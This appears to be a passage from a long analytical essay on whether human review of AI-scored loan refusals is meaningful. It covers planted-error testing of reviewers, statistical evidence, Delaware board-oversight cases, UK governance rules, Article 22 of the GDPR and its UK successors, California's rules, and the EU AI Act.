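The formula accounts for luck, but not for differences between planted errors and real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening*, had 51 airport screeners rate 600 test images. The screeners considered 34% of the images unrealistic, either because the fake item seemed to pass through another object or lie at an odd angle, or because no terrorist would hide it there, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Screeners at the airport caught 88% of fake threats on average, but some of those may have been easy to spot because they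 were unrealistic. Worse, screeners might learn to look for signs of fakery instead of weapons.

The bank has the same problem if every fictitious applicant has a round-number salary and no middle name. It could make its tests more realistic by reusing real mistakes from past complaints, with the personal details changed, but those are only the mistakes that somebody noticed. The bank cannot plant kinds of error that nobody there has discovered, and those may matter most, so a catch rate is evidence only about the kinds of error in the test.

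Airport screeners know that their employer tests them, but not which bags contain a fake threat. The bank's officers should likewise know that they are tested, but not which cases contain planted errors. If this knowledge makes them more careful and the tests never stop, the extra care is real and benefits applicants. If everyone knows a test will last only one week, the result may hold only for that week. Under AS 2201, auditors should vary their tests from year to year so that companies cannot predict them, and a bank could do the same with the timing and type of its planted errors.

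### Testing on live decisions

The most realistic test uses the officers' ordinary queue, where real people are waiting for an answer. The bank could add fictitious applications to the queue or change the system's recommendation on a real application.

Fictitious applications do little harm. Real applicants wait slightly longer, and the bank has to make sure that no fictitious loan ends up in its accounts. Changing the recommendation on a real application is much more serious. If the officer misses the planted error, the bank will refuse the applicant a loan because of an experiment he never agreed to join. A minimum safeguard, based on the airport rule of examining the bag again without the fake item, would be to hold every altered decision until an officer has reviewed the true recommendation. Even then, the applicant might lose the house he was trying to buy because of the delay. A good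 fictitious file tests nearly the same thing, so a lender seems to have little need to take that risk.

The bank should also use the scores fairly. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. If the bank did this with only 20 planted errors, it would often penalise officers for bad luck, since an officer who catches 90% of errors in the long run will miss four or more out of 20 about 13% of the time. A low score on such a short test is a reason to offer the officer training, or to ask whether she has enough time.

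### From the catch rate to one applicant

Suppose the bank tests its review process well and finds that its officers nearly always open the file and usually catch the error. The man it refused wants to know whether anybody read his application. The bank replies that its officers read almost every file, so somebody very probably read his. That seems to more than meet the usual civil standard of "more likely than not".

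Philosophers and lawyers have long argued about whether statistical evidence of this kind can prove what happened in one case. In the Blue Bus problem, a bus forces a driver off the road at night. The driver cannot say which company ran the bus, but one company runs 80% of the buses in town. A Massachusetts driver lost a similar case, *Smith v Rapid Transit*, in 1945, although the company she sued was the only one licensed to run buses on that street. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. If the organisers sue a spectator at random, that spectator is more likely than not to be a gatecrasher, yet most people think he should win.

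Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), argued that such cases lack evidence with the right causal connection to the particular event. The company's share of the town's buses has no such connection to this accident. Similarly, the officers' catch rate in a March test is not an effect of anything they did with this man's file in June. A log entry showing that an officer opened his bank statement does have that connection, because the officer's action produced it.

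David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher, in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012), ask whether the evidence would have been different if the facts had been different. If nobody had opened the man's file, a working log would have been different, but the March catch rate would have been the same. They think courts should care about this mainly because of incentives. A spectator who knows the court will rely on attendance figures has little reason to buy a ticket, since his own ticket barely changes them. If a good test result counted as proof that officers had read every file, an officer could skip one and the bank would still have its proof.

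The legal scholar Frederick Schauer has argued in reply that all evidence is ultimately statistical. Logs fail and witnesses misremember, and we trust them because they are usually right. That is true, but even a fallible log can depend on what happened to the particular file. A harder objection is that ignoring good statistics leads to more mistakes. If officers read 95% of files, a court that always found that the officer had read the file would be right in 95% of randomly chosen cases. Requiring more than the statistic means accepting some extra errors for the sake of better incentives or fairness to the individual.

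In American federal courts, Rule 406 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets an organisation use its routine practice to help show what it did on a particular occasion, though that may not be enough on its own. The legal scholar David Kaye pointed out that a party who offers only statistics when better evidence should exist invites suspicion. The bank should have a log for this man's file, so a judge may well wonder why it is offering averages instead.

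The bank's argument also has a statistical flaw, because applicants who sue are more likely than others to have been wrongly refused. Suppose officers open 95% of files and catch 95% of the errors in the files they open. Out of 2,000 wrong refusals, they never open 100, and they miss the error in 95 of the 1,900 they do open. Of the 195 people who remain wrongly refused, 100, or 51%, had files that nobody opened. So if the man's refusal was wrong, then on the bank's own excellent figures it is slightly more likely than not that nobody opened his file.

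Test results are more useful alongside a log. If the log shows that Ruth opened the right bank statement, and she catches most planted errors of that kind, we have more reason to think she examined the statement properly.

The applicant faces the same difficulty if he relies on statistics. Proof that officers open only one file in five would be damning for the bank, but his file might have been among those they opened. To find out, he needs the log for his own file, which the bank holds.

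## What boards can be shown and must show

The bank's directors will never see the refused applicant's file. Managers tell them about thousands of files, and if the lending system causes a scandal, the directors may have to show shareholders or a regulator what they did with that information. Testing whether officers catch errors requires planted errors and repeated reviews, but the law often requires much less of directors.

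### A duty to try

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts have done a lot to define how closely directors must monitor a business. Suppose the bank is a Delaware company that has paid a large fine because its lending system broke the law while officers clicked "approve". The refused applicants cannot sue the directors for poor monitoring, because directors owe this duty to the company and its shareholders. A shareholder can sue on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company.

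The duty takes its name from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health care company that had paid heavily to settle a government investigation. The judge wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to ensure that information about legal compliance reaches them in time. He also called a claim that directors breached this duty "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win.

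The Delaware Supreme Court's *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) confirmed the duty and held that directors breach it if they set up no reporting system at all, or if they have one and consciously fail to monitor it. Cleary Gottlieb's *Delaware Supreme Court Confirms Extremely Heavy Burden to Hold Directors Liable* quotes a further requirement that, in either case, the directors must have known they were not doing their duty. The company in *Stone* owned a bank, AmSouth, and had paid $50 million in fines because employees broke a law on reporting suspicious transactions. Its directors still won, having approved procedures, put particular staff in charge of compliance and relied on periodic reports from them.

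Bad faith is hard to prove because the shareholder has to show what was in the directors' minds, and careless directors can be honest. Carelessness alone is rarely worth suing over, since Delaware lets companies shield directors from paying damages for it. The judge in *Caremark* defended this leniency because he thought that if courts made directors pay whenever a decision looked foolish afterwards, directors would avoid risks that shareholders want companies to take. Few *Caremark* claims get far. A contributor to the CLS Blue Sky Blog describes a case against Meta's directors and officers in July 2025 as perhaps the first involving a public company director to go to trial, 29 years after *Caremark*.

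### Ice cream and listeria

The best-known case about directors who set up no system concerns Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. According to the shareholder's allegations, as recounted by Chief Justice Strine in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), inspectors had been finding problems at Blue Bell's plants since 2009, and managers received ten positive listeria tests in 2014 alone. The minutes of that year's board meetings mention sanitation once, when an executive reported that an outside auditor's inspection "went well". The board had no food safety committee and no regular time to discuss the subject, and it did not require managers to pass on safety reports.

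The lower court dismissed the claim, reasoning that the shareholder was complaining about how well the company's controls worked. The Supreme Court reversed. The directors had pointed to Blue Bell's safety manuals, government inspections and occasional outside audits. According to Strine, these showed at best that managers were nominally following the rules, and did not suggest that the board had its own system for monitoring safety. A bank director who said "our officers sign every refusal, and we comply with the AI Act" would be making much the same defence.

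However, the court said it was judging only whether the directors had tried to set up a system, not how effective the system was. A bank board that received a page on AI lending every quarter and asked questions about it would probably pass, even if the bank's officers caught only one in ten wrong refusals, unless the page showed this and the directors did nothing.

The court also gave weight to food safety being "mission critical" for Blue Bell, which sold almost nothing but ice cream. A lender whose whole business is AI-scored personal loans seems to be in a very similar position. The comparison doesn't hold for a large bank that makes a few such loans, so its directors could probably leave more to managers.

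### What a missing paper trail proves

*Marchand* decided only that the lawsuit against Blue Bell's directors could continue, not that a board without records has breached its duty. At that stage the court had to draw every reasonable inference in the shareholder's favour. The absence of any discussion of listeria in the minutes, together with the missing committee and reporting rules, supported an inference that the directors had made no effort. The shareholder still had to prove it after discovery, the compulsory handing over of documents. If the directors had discussed listeria every month, they could then have said so under oath and produced their emails.

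Minutes matter so much because a shareholder needs particular facts before the lawsuit has properly begun. To get them, shareholders can use Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law to demand a company's books and records. Mondaq's *Delaware Court of Chancery Sustains Caremark Claims in Shareholder Derivative Action* describes a case at Regions, an American bank that had agreed to pay a $50 million penalty and about $141 million to customers. A shareholder made a demand in October 2022, received nearly 20,000 pages, and used them to bring claims that the bank tried and failed to have dismissed. Delaware narrowed Section 220 in 2025, so a shareholder today would probably get less, mainly minutes and the papers that went to the board, which makes those documents more important.

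The shareholder must also ask the board to sue, or show that asking would be futile because at least half the directors could not decide impartially. In the part of the Blue Bell case about two executives, the shareholder needed eight directors who could not be impartial, and the lower court found seven. The Supreme Court found an eighth, a former finance chief who owed his career to the chief executive's family. The family had also led a campaign that raised over $450,000 to name a college building after him.

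Good records can hurt directors too. If Dana's complaint about her eight-second limit reached the board and the minutes showed that the directors moved straight on to the next item, those minutes would be among the shareholder's best evidence of a conscious failure to act. The remedy is to deal with the complaint, since a board that stops keeping minutes to avoid this problem starts to look like Blue Bell's. In their article *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the lawyers Zeberkiewicz and Greco (2020) read the case of that name as guidance on how a board can show it has met its duty.

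### Managers who keep bad news to themselves

Directors depend on managers for nearly everything they know about the company. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023) held that senior managers, called officers in American company law, have a duty of oversight, as directors do. Shareholders accused McDonald's head of human resources of ignoring warning signs of sexual harassment at the company, which had disciplined him for harassment in 2018. The court found that they had stated a valid claim, but its later *Order Granting Dismissal Under Rule 23.1* dismissed the claim because the shareholders had neither asked the board to sue him nor shown that asking would be futile.

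The ruling on officers' duty still matters. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2024 Caremark Developments*, officers must report red flags in their own area to those above them, and may also have to report an especially egregious one outside it. The bank's head of lending could not safely tell the board that "a person reviews every refusal" while knowing that most of the officers reviewing them see only a score.

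### The duty applied to AI

*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that, by mid-May 2026, no Delaware court had decided a claim that directors failed to oversee AI risk. None seems to have done so since. In the nearest case, from 2024, a shareholder alleged that a telecommunications company had failed to stop its parent company from centralising customer data to train AI (Law360, 2024). The judge dismissed the case because the shareholder had not shown that asking the board to sue would be futile, so the ruling offers little guidance on how directors should oversee a lending system.

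Bongiorno and colleagues point out that AI systems are often black boxes, which complicates internal monitoring. That could help directors in court, because it is harder to prove that they ignored a warning if the system gave none. But a board that knows its lending software is opaque has good reason to ask for tests of the officers who check it.

A recent Delaware decision on Boeing's board is probably the best guide to how a court would treat such a board. In January 2024 a door plug blew out of a Boeing plane above Portland, Oregon, and shareholders sued over what they called dozens of red flags. Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case in August because the board had robust reporting mechanisms and had used its business judgement. The board had overhauled its oversight and created a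 safety committee after the two 737 Max crashes. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (2026) sums up the law as requiring a good-faith effort from directors, not infallibility.

### The British declaration

British rules for listed companies cover the results of a board's oversight as well as the effort. Under Provision 29 of the UK Corporate Governance Code, a board should review its company's controls at least once a year, then declare in the annual report whether the "material" ones were effective on the balance sheet date. It should also explain how it monitored them and describe any that were not working. The provision covers accounting periods beginning on or after 1 January 2026, so the first declarations will appear in 2027. According to PwC, it applies to most commercial companies with shares listed in London, which must comply or explain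 why they have not.

Human review of loan refusals could be a material control, but the bank's board decides whether it is one. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which publishes the Code, will not tell companies which controls to choose. The FRC's *Provision 29 Mythbuster* states that most companies seem to have identified between 30 and 50 material controls, and some financial companies more. Companies need not list these controls or describe how they tested them. A reader of the bank's annual report may therefore be unable to tell whether "our material controls were effective" covers the loan officers' reviews.

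The declaration also describes only a single day. If a bank's financial year ends in December, and its officers stopped reading files in March but the bank fixed the problem in November, it would not have to mention the failure unless it had become public. Nobody outside the bank has to check that the declaration is true. According to the FRC's *Mythbuster* (2026), the auditor reads it and considers whether it conflicts with the accounts or the audit's findings, but need not test the controls behind it.

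A board's declaration is a kind of sign-off, and it may reveal little about what the directors examined before making it. Forvis Mazars' *Provision 29* reports that in the FRC's review of November 2025, before the new rule took effect, only 40% of companies gave meaningful detail on what their controls review covered or who carried it out. The new rule should improve on that because it requires boards to describe their monitoring, although the FRC expects most reports to run to two pages at most.

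### A named senior manager

In British finance, regulators can also pursue individuals. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, a bank must record each senior manager's responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in one manager's area, regulators can act against that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Dana's signature is therefore no defence for the manager responsible for lending. Regulators would judge what that manager did, such as asking how long reviews take, paying for enough staff or stopping the system after a bad test.

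The law firm Addleshaw Goddard considers management information and ongoing monitoring essential here, but thinks the regime does not provide a full answer for AI that replaces human decisions altogether. Even so, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, reaffirmed in June 2026 that it will rely on existing rules and does not plan special ones for AI, according to Buzzacott's *AI in asset management*. In October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). The lawyer David Rundle complained that they did little to clarify what the regulator expects (*BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026).

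Officials have been more open about their doubts over human review. In May 2026, executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, questioned using human review to govern AI and suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). The following month, a deputy governor of the Bank of England said in a speech that relying on a human in the loop for everything AI agents do is "unlikely to be realistic" (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*).

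Breeden was talking about agents that trade and make payments, often faster than anyone could follow. A loan refusal can wait half an hour while Ruth reads the file, so a bank could not fairly cite the speech as a reason to stop reviewing refusals. The Bank of England has not abandoned human review either. In its *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), a group of outside experts lists it alongside adversarial testing and auditable records of decisions. The sensible reading for a board is that review is one control among several, and that a senior manager remains accountable if it fails.

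### When the system changes after approval

A board can also end up answering for a system it never really approved. Erpenbach, in *Board Oversight of AI*, a post on the Oxford Business Law Blog in July 2026, argues roughly as follows:

1. An organisation approves an AI system for a particular role.
2. That role can change while the approval, the documents and the entry in the risk register stay the same.
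3. So a valid approval does not show that anybody has approved what the system does now.

The change may come from a provider's update, a new data source or a link to another tool. It can also come from the staff. In Erpenbach's example, a tool introduced to support decisions ends up making them, because people defer to it and the human sign-off becomes a formality. At the bank, a committee might have approved the score as one of several things for an officer to consider. Two years later, officers might have a minute per file and follow the score. The paperwork would be in order, but it would no longer describe how the bank lends.

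She proposes a "functional continuity review", a periodic check that the system still shapes the same decision, carries the same risk and falls under the same duty as when the organisation signed it off. Under her proposal, material updates, changes of provider and new integrations could reopen the approval. At each review, the board would ask what the system does now and who relies on it, and record whether its role is still the approved one.

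The argument is convincing, but Erpenbach gives no figures on how often roles change like this, and a lot depends on what counts as "material". Some providers update their models every few weeks, and a board that reconsidered its approval each time would soon be approving updates without scrutiny. It would be more practical for managers to repeat the planted-error test after each significant update, since the new version's catch rate may differ, and to go back to the board if the result or the system's role has changed.

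That would still miss officers who gradually stop thinking for themselves, because that change isn't tied to a software update. The board would have to notice it in the figures, for example if review times and overrides both fell while the software stayed the same.

### A useful report on the loan system

A board could learn most of what it needs from two or three pages each quarter.

| Subject | What the report would contain |
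|---|---|
| Role | Which decisions the system shapes, how many it shaped last quarter, and how many of those a person reviewed |
| Changes | New model versions, data sources and cut-off scores, and whether the approved role still fits |
| Errors caught | How many errors the bank planted, how many officers missed, and the 95% lower bound on the catch rate |
| Errors added | The share of correct recommendations that officers overturned |
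| Errors left | What independent officers found when they repeated a random sample of reviews |
| Working conditions | Typical and shortest review times, cases per officer, and how many officers lack the authority to grant the loan |
| Bad news | Upheld complaints, warnings from staff, and proof drills the bank failed |
| Action | What managers will fix, by when, and which senior manager is responsible |

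Managers will be most tempted to leave out the row for bad news. Blue Bell's directors heard only the favourable news about food safety. Somebody outside the lending department, such as the bank's internal auditors, should therefore choose what goes in that row and be able to speak to directors without the head of lending present.

The report should also give more than averages, so that boards can see cases of people like Dana. An average review time of five minutes sounds reasonable, but one team could be spending eight seconds on each case.

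Directors should decide in advance what result would make them act. They might agree that if the lower bound on the catch rate falls below 80%, the bank will stop refusing loans on the system's advice until a new test gives a better result. The minutes can then record the figure, the questions directors asked and what the bank did in response. That would be far more than Delaware law seems to require, and it would give a British board a proper basis for its declaration.

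### What a certificate or outside audit adds

Directors may prefer to buy independent assurance, such as certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. A certificate means that an outside body found that the organisation's arrangements for managing AI met the standard. It doesn't show what share of wrong refusals the bank's loan officers catch. The bank could have good policies, a trained committee and a certificate while its officers still miss most of them.

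An outside audit can be much more informative if the auditor plants errors or repeats a sample of reviews. These tests give the board evidence it could not easily get from managers whose bonuses depend on lending. An audit that only confirms the bank has a review procedure adds little. Directors should ask which kind of audit they are paying for, who chose the sample, and which version of the software was running at the time.

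The Delaware cases show why the subject of an audit matters. Blue Bell's outside audit concerned sanitation in its plants. The board mentioned it only once, briefly, and this did not persuade the court that directors had a system for monitoring safety. In *Stone*, an outside report helped the directors because it described what the board itself had done, including the policies it approved and the reports it relied on. Strine lists a board's use of outside monitors, auditors or consultants among the facts that usually defeat oversight claims. Ideally, a bank's directors would have both an audit of the officers' reviews and a record of their own response to it.

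Reuters reported in December 2026 that the White House had given six AI companies until 31 December to hire outside auditors, who will examine the companies' safety controls, not individual decisions such as a loan refusal. Even if the bank's provider were one of the six, the bank's board would not learn from its audit whether Dana had time to open a file.

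## What regulators require and can demand

A data protection regulator, unlike the bank's directors, can ask to see a single applicant's file. It can also decide that a refusal was automated even though an officer clicked on it. The applicant then has rights that the bank may have ignored. The EU, the UK and California each have a legal test for whether a decision counts as automated.

### The European test

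Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way, as refusing a loan does. An organisation may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

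Article 22 does not explain what a real human role would be. Europe's data protection authorities did so in guidelines revised in 2018, warning organisations not to avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement". Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The ICO added in a 2019 summary of the regulators' guidance that reviewers should weigh up the recommendation and not "routinely" apply it. Dana fails this test because she sees only a score.

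In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the credit score itself. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a large credit agency. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it described its method in general terms but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions.

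The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans almost every time. The judges also worried that if only the lender's action counted as a decision, the woman could not demand an explanation from the agency, and the lender usually could not give one.

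The court did not say how heavily a lender must rely on a score before it "draws strongly" on it. The case also concerned a score that one company passed to another, whereas our bank runs the software itself and so answers for both the score and the refusal. The court's reasoning is still awkward for the bank because it depends on how far the score determines the outcome, and officers' clicks have little effect on the outcome if they almost always follow the score.

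### Uber's two reviewers

Dutch judgments on the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola show what kind of proof fails. Several drivers sued Uber in Amsterdam after it closed their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber replied that its software only flagged suspicious behaviour, that a specialist team then investigated, and that two employees had to agree before it closed an account. A district court accepted this in 2021.

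In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had not shown that human involvement in its decisions was much more than a purely symbolic act. Uber had described a procedure but had not explained, for example, what qualifications and knowledge the employees who carried it out had. Requiring two employees did not help, because two people who know too little can approve a machine's decision as easily as one can.

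Uber would probably have done better in court if it had produced training records, the material its employees saw about each driver, and examples of drivers they had cleared after the software flagged them. Ola had even less evidence of human review. Its software deducted money from drivers' pay for rides it classed as invalid, and the courts found no real human involvement in those deductions.

Hennis (2026), in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, points out that Uber built its own system and still owed its drivers meaningful human involvement, because Article 22 does not distinguish between developers and deployers. A bank therefore cannot answer an Article 22 complaint by saying that the software company designed the screen.

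### The British rules since February

In the UK, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox writes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that they do not apply retroactively, so the old article still governs a loan that a bank refused in January. The legal blog Inside Privacy quotes the ICO describing the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

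Each article has a separate job:

- **Article 22A** defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement".
- **Article 22B** restricts automated decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.
- **Article 22C** requires safeguards for the automated decisions that remain lawful. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.
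- **Article 22D** lets ministers specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a chapter of its draft guidance, gives five criteria for meaningful involvement. The reviewer should assess the decision when the review can still affect the outcome, be able to influence it, and have the discretion and authority to alter it. The reviewer should also have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and should consider the data and factors behind the decision.

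The ICO expects reviewers to apply these criteria every time they decide about a person, and organisations to record how the reviewer was involved. Spot checks are not enough, because they miss some decisions. A bank can learn a lot about its error rate by repeating a random sample of reviews, but this does not make the other refusals human decisions.

Some automatic refusals are not automated decisions, though. In the ICO's example, a person at a business decides which payment cards to accept, and a machine only applies that decision. By the same logic, a bank that rejects all applicants under 18 is applying a human rule. A cut-off score is different because the system has to evaluate each applicant to produce the score.

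Ruth is a harder case than Dana because she could read the whole file but skips the bank statements. She has not taken the relevant data into account, so her refusal could well count as solely automated, even if a colleague with the same job and the same screen makes decisions that count as human. To settle the question, the bank needs a record of what Ruth did with this file, since a job description cannot show that.

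All of this is still the ICO's draft view, published for consultation on 31 March. A document on the ICO's website from 13 November still called the guidance "forthcoming". On 30 September, a new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions and existing powers, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026) describes regulations, in force since 12 May, that also require the Commission to write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

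A draft impact assessment by the ICO (2026) found evidence that organisations apply "meaningful involvement" inconsistently, which the code could help clear up.

### California's narrower rule

The California Privacy Protection Agency initially proposed to cover many human decisions as well as automated ones. Its *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) included technology that "substantially facilitates" human decision-making, such as a score that a reviewer uses as a primary factor. That definition would have covered Ruth's work even when she did it well.

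The final rules dropped this. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* notes that they exclude decisions made with "human involvement". To qualify, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. Dana would not qualify because she has no other information to analyse.

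Businesses already using such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They will have to give people notice, a way to opt out and access to information about how the technology reached the decision. The opt-out has exceptions, including one for businesses that offer an appeal to a human. The rules may matter less to our bank than to an employer, because California's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial privacy statute.

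### The tests against the five conditions

| Condition | EU guidelines and rulings | UK draft guidance | California's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | All the relevant data | The data and factors behind the decision | The output and any other relevant information |
| Competence | Competence to change the decision; Uber failed to show what its staff knew | Training in the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Knowing how to interpret and use the output |
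| Authority | Authority to change the decision | Discretion and authority to alter it | Authority to make or change it |
| Time | No minimum | No minimum, but the review must come before the decision takes effect | No minimum |
| Independence | No routine acceptance; under *SCHUFA*, a score can itself be the decision if the lender draws strongly on it | Active involvement and real influence, not a token gesture | The reviewer's own analysis |

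The tests agree most closely on the authority condition. None sets a minimum review time, so an organisation could argue that nine seconds were enough, and a regulator would have to show that nobody could have considered the relevant data in that time.

The larger omission is the catch rate, the share of wrong decisions that a reviewer catches. The three tests concern only her part in the decision, so she can pass them all and still miss most wrong refusals. A regulator that accepts a bank's human review has therefore accepted something close to the third of the four claims in a sign-off (that the reviewer was able to reach a different result), but not that reviews catch errors.

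### How the AI Act divides the work

The EU's AI Act regulates the AI system itself and gives separate duties to the software company that provides it and the bank that deploys it. The Act lists assessing individuals' creditworthiness as a high-risk use. Under Article 14, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider can build the necessary measures into the software or specify measures for the deployer to put in place. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to competent people who have authority and support.

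Whether the provider or the bank is responsible depends on why Dana sees only a score. If the software cannot display anything else, the provider has probably failed to meet Article 14. If the software can show the reasons but the bank has switched them off to save time, the bank is responsible.

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a deployer also acquires the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes it high-risk. A bank that adapted a general-purpose chatbot to score loan applicants could become responsible for all of Article 14.

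Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Banks must keep them with the records that financial services law already requires.

Article 12 requires these logs to record who verified a result only for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. For those systems, Article 14 generally also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anybody acts on it. The Act has no equivalent requirements for loans, so a bank could comply with Article 12 and still be unable to show which officer reviewed a refusal or what the officer read.

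Before the bank first uses a system to score individuals for credit, it must assess the likely effect on people's fundamental rights, describe in writing how it will carry out human oversight, and notify the authority of the results. This gives the bank a description of its oversight, as Uber had.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The amendment of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that existing EU safety law covers, such as medical devices. According to the Commission's draft, most systems in use before a cut-off date must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

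### A human role does not lower the risk category

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, published for consultation on 19 May 2026, a system that only advises a human can still be high-risk, because human involvement does not change a system's status. Its status depends on the purpose the provider intends, which the Commission looks for in sales material as well as in the instructions. A provider that markets its software for lending therefore cannot avoid high-risk status by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service.

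Under the Act, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a preparatory task, or because it checks a completed human assessment and does not replace or influence that assessment without proper human review. These exceptions do not cover systems that profile people. Using personal data to predict whether somebody will repay a loan is profiling, so a credit-scoring system stays high-risk regardless of how many officers review its scores.

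The guidelines do not appear to be final, and even the final version will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission plans separate guidelines on how to meet the high-risk requirements. Those will matter more to our bank, because its system is clearly high-risk and it needs to know how much "support" an officer must have.

### What an inspector can ask for

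The GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply. Someone who applies to a bank and suspects that nobody read his file can complain to the regulator without proving it first. The regulator can then audit the bank, enter its premises and order it to hand over any information the regulator needs.

An inspector who wanted to test the claim "an officer reviewed this refusal" could reasonably ask for:

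- the decision record for this applicant, including what the officer's screen showed;
- her training record and her lending limit on that day;
- the number of cases she handled that day, and how long each took;
- refusals that she and her colleagues overturned, with their reasons;
- emails and targets in which managers discussed speed or overrides.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also lets the regulator require current and former staff to answer questions in an interview when it suspects a breach. If Dana, the officer, explained the eight-second limit there, the bank would have trouble presenting her signature as proof of a review.

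The AI Act will also let authorities see a provider's technical documentation, its training and testing data and, in limited circumstances, the source code. When a bank itself uses a high-risk system, the authority will normally be the national financial supervisor, which already inspects the bank's lending.

A regulator may have the power to inspect AI decisions but lack the staff to do it. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that at least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI and that none is dedicated to it. In February 2026, regulators told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that legal powers alone would not be enough. Most banks will probably never have to defend a particular sign-off to an inspector unless an applicant complains.

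### What sanctions have followed

Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking Article 22. Actual fines have been much smaller, and they have mainly been for missing explanations and safeguards.

The closest case to our bank's comes from Berlin. A customer with a good credit score and a high, regular income applied online for a credit card, and the bank's algorithm refused him. When he asked why, the bank described its scoring in general terms but would not explain his own case, so he had no sensible way to contest the refusal. In 2023 Berlin's data protection commissioner fined the bank €300,000.

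Italy's authority went further in November 2024, fining Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo, €5 million for several breaches. Foodinho's software scored riders, allocated their shifts and could exclude them from the platform. The authority found that the company had not properly given riders the right to human intervention in these decisions or the right to contest them.

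Courts can also impose financial penalties. In October 2023 the Amsterdam district court held that Uber owed €584,000 in penalties for failing to give two drivers the explanations the appeal court had ordered.

The amount of the fine did not depend on a measured catch rate in any of these cases. The Berlin bank was fined because it would not explain a refusal, which is much easier for a regulator to prove than an officer clicking without thinking. A lender worried about fines should therefore make sure it can explain each refusal before it spends money on better signatures. The fines do not compensate the applicant, who would have to seek damages separately.

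Under the AI Act, a provider or deployer that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can lead to a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1%. A bank could face the second fine for telling its supervisor that "an officer reviews every refusal" while knowing that officers see only a score.

### When a signature takes rights away

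Under Article 22, its British replacement and California's rules, safeguards for automated decisions do not apply when a human has a real role. Some businesses will see this as a way to avoid the safeguards. The National Law Review tells readers that they can use the technology and avoid California's "burdensome compliance activities" if human involvement is sufficient.

If the British bank admits that software refused the man with the repaid debt, it has to tell him so, let him point to the payment on his bank statement, and have a person look at it. If the bank persuades everyone that Dana's click was meaningful, he loses those rights. He can still complain and ask for a copy of his data, but he may not learn that a score decided his case. Paying Dana for eight seconds is also cheaper for the bank than paying a team to handle challenges.

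Honest review also reduces the rights of the person affected by the decision. Suppose Ruth reads the whole file but misreads the date of the payment. Her involvement was real, so Article 22C does not apply, and that person has fewer rights against her mistake than if the software had made it.

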